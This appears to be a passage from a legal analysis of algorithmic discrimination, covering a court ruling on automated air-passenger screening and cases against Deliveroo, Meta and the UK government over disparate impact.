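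The Court ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. It reasoned that such systems might be too opaque for anyone to find out why the program had flagged a passenger, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work so that they can decide whether to go to court. The judge hearing the case must be able to examine both, subject to limits for state security.

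Manual review mattered because the automated checks made so many mistakes. In 2018 and 2019, officials found that at least five out of six people flagged by the checks were false matches. The Court required officials to follow clear and objective rules when reviewing matches, and to check that the automated processing did not discriminate. It also expected member states to revise the criteria regularly to reduce false matches.

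These requirements come from the rights to privacy and data protection and from the wording of this Directive, so they do not ban machine learning in lending or hiring. It is less clear what they mean for a passenger-screening model that developers train once and then leave unchanged. Such a model may be just as difficult to explain as one that changes its own weights. A police unit that wants to use one would at least have to show officials, passengers and judges why the model flags people.

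*Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* criticises the Court for overlooking the quality and representativeness of the data and officials' tendency to trust a computer's result. It also objects that the Court gave little guidance on how to make its safeguards effective in every member state. The criticism about data is the most serious here. If border police have mostly searched travellers from a few countries, criteria derived from their records will lead officials to keep singling out travellers from those countries, even if the criteria are fixed, transparent and perfectly applied. The regular revision that the Court requires could reveal this bias only if officials also learn about the passengers whom the criteria did not flag.

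### How seldom the source is examined

None of the claimants had to reconstruct a model or find the cause of the disparity to start a case. The Bologna judge relied on the ranking's rules, the English judges on common experience of maternity leave, and the Dutch Institute on an experiment with advertisements. It helped that the claimants were challenging systems that were used on thousands of people and that they could describe or test from outside.

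How well the organisation could explain itself mattered more. Deliveroo did not reveal how it calculated scores, and Meta could not show that it monitored its algorithm sufficiently. The British government had detailed witness statements, and briefing notes from the time showed that officials had compared several ways to help mothers. The notes also showed that officials had initially overlooked the problem, but on balance they helped the government's case. A lender that tests alternative models and records why it rejected them follows the same approach.

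The Court of Appeal came closest to examining the source of the disadvantage. It compared past profits with the quantity they were supposed to represent and found that they misrepresented it for mothers. But it used this finding only to establish the disadvantage. On justification, it asked whether a correction had been practicable in the time available, and did not say that an inaccurate measure requires a stronger justification than an accurate one.

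Judges have rarely needed to go further. If an organisation fails to prove a legitimate aim, it loses before the court has to decide whether its data were right, and if it discloses nothing, the judge has no data to examine. Hacker's distinction would matter most in a case where the organisation discloses its model, proves a genuine need and argues that the groups really differ. None of these defendants offered evidence for such a defence. The decisions therefore do not confirm that a real difference between groups makes a disparity easier to justify, or show how a court would check that the difference is real.
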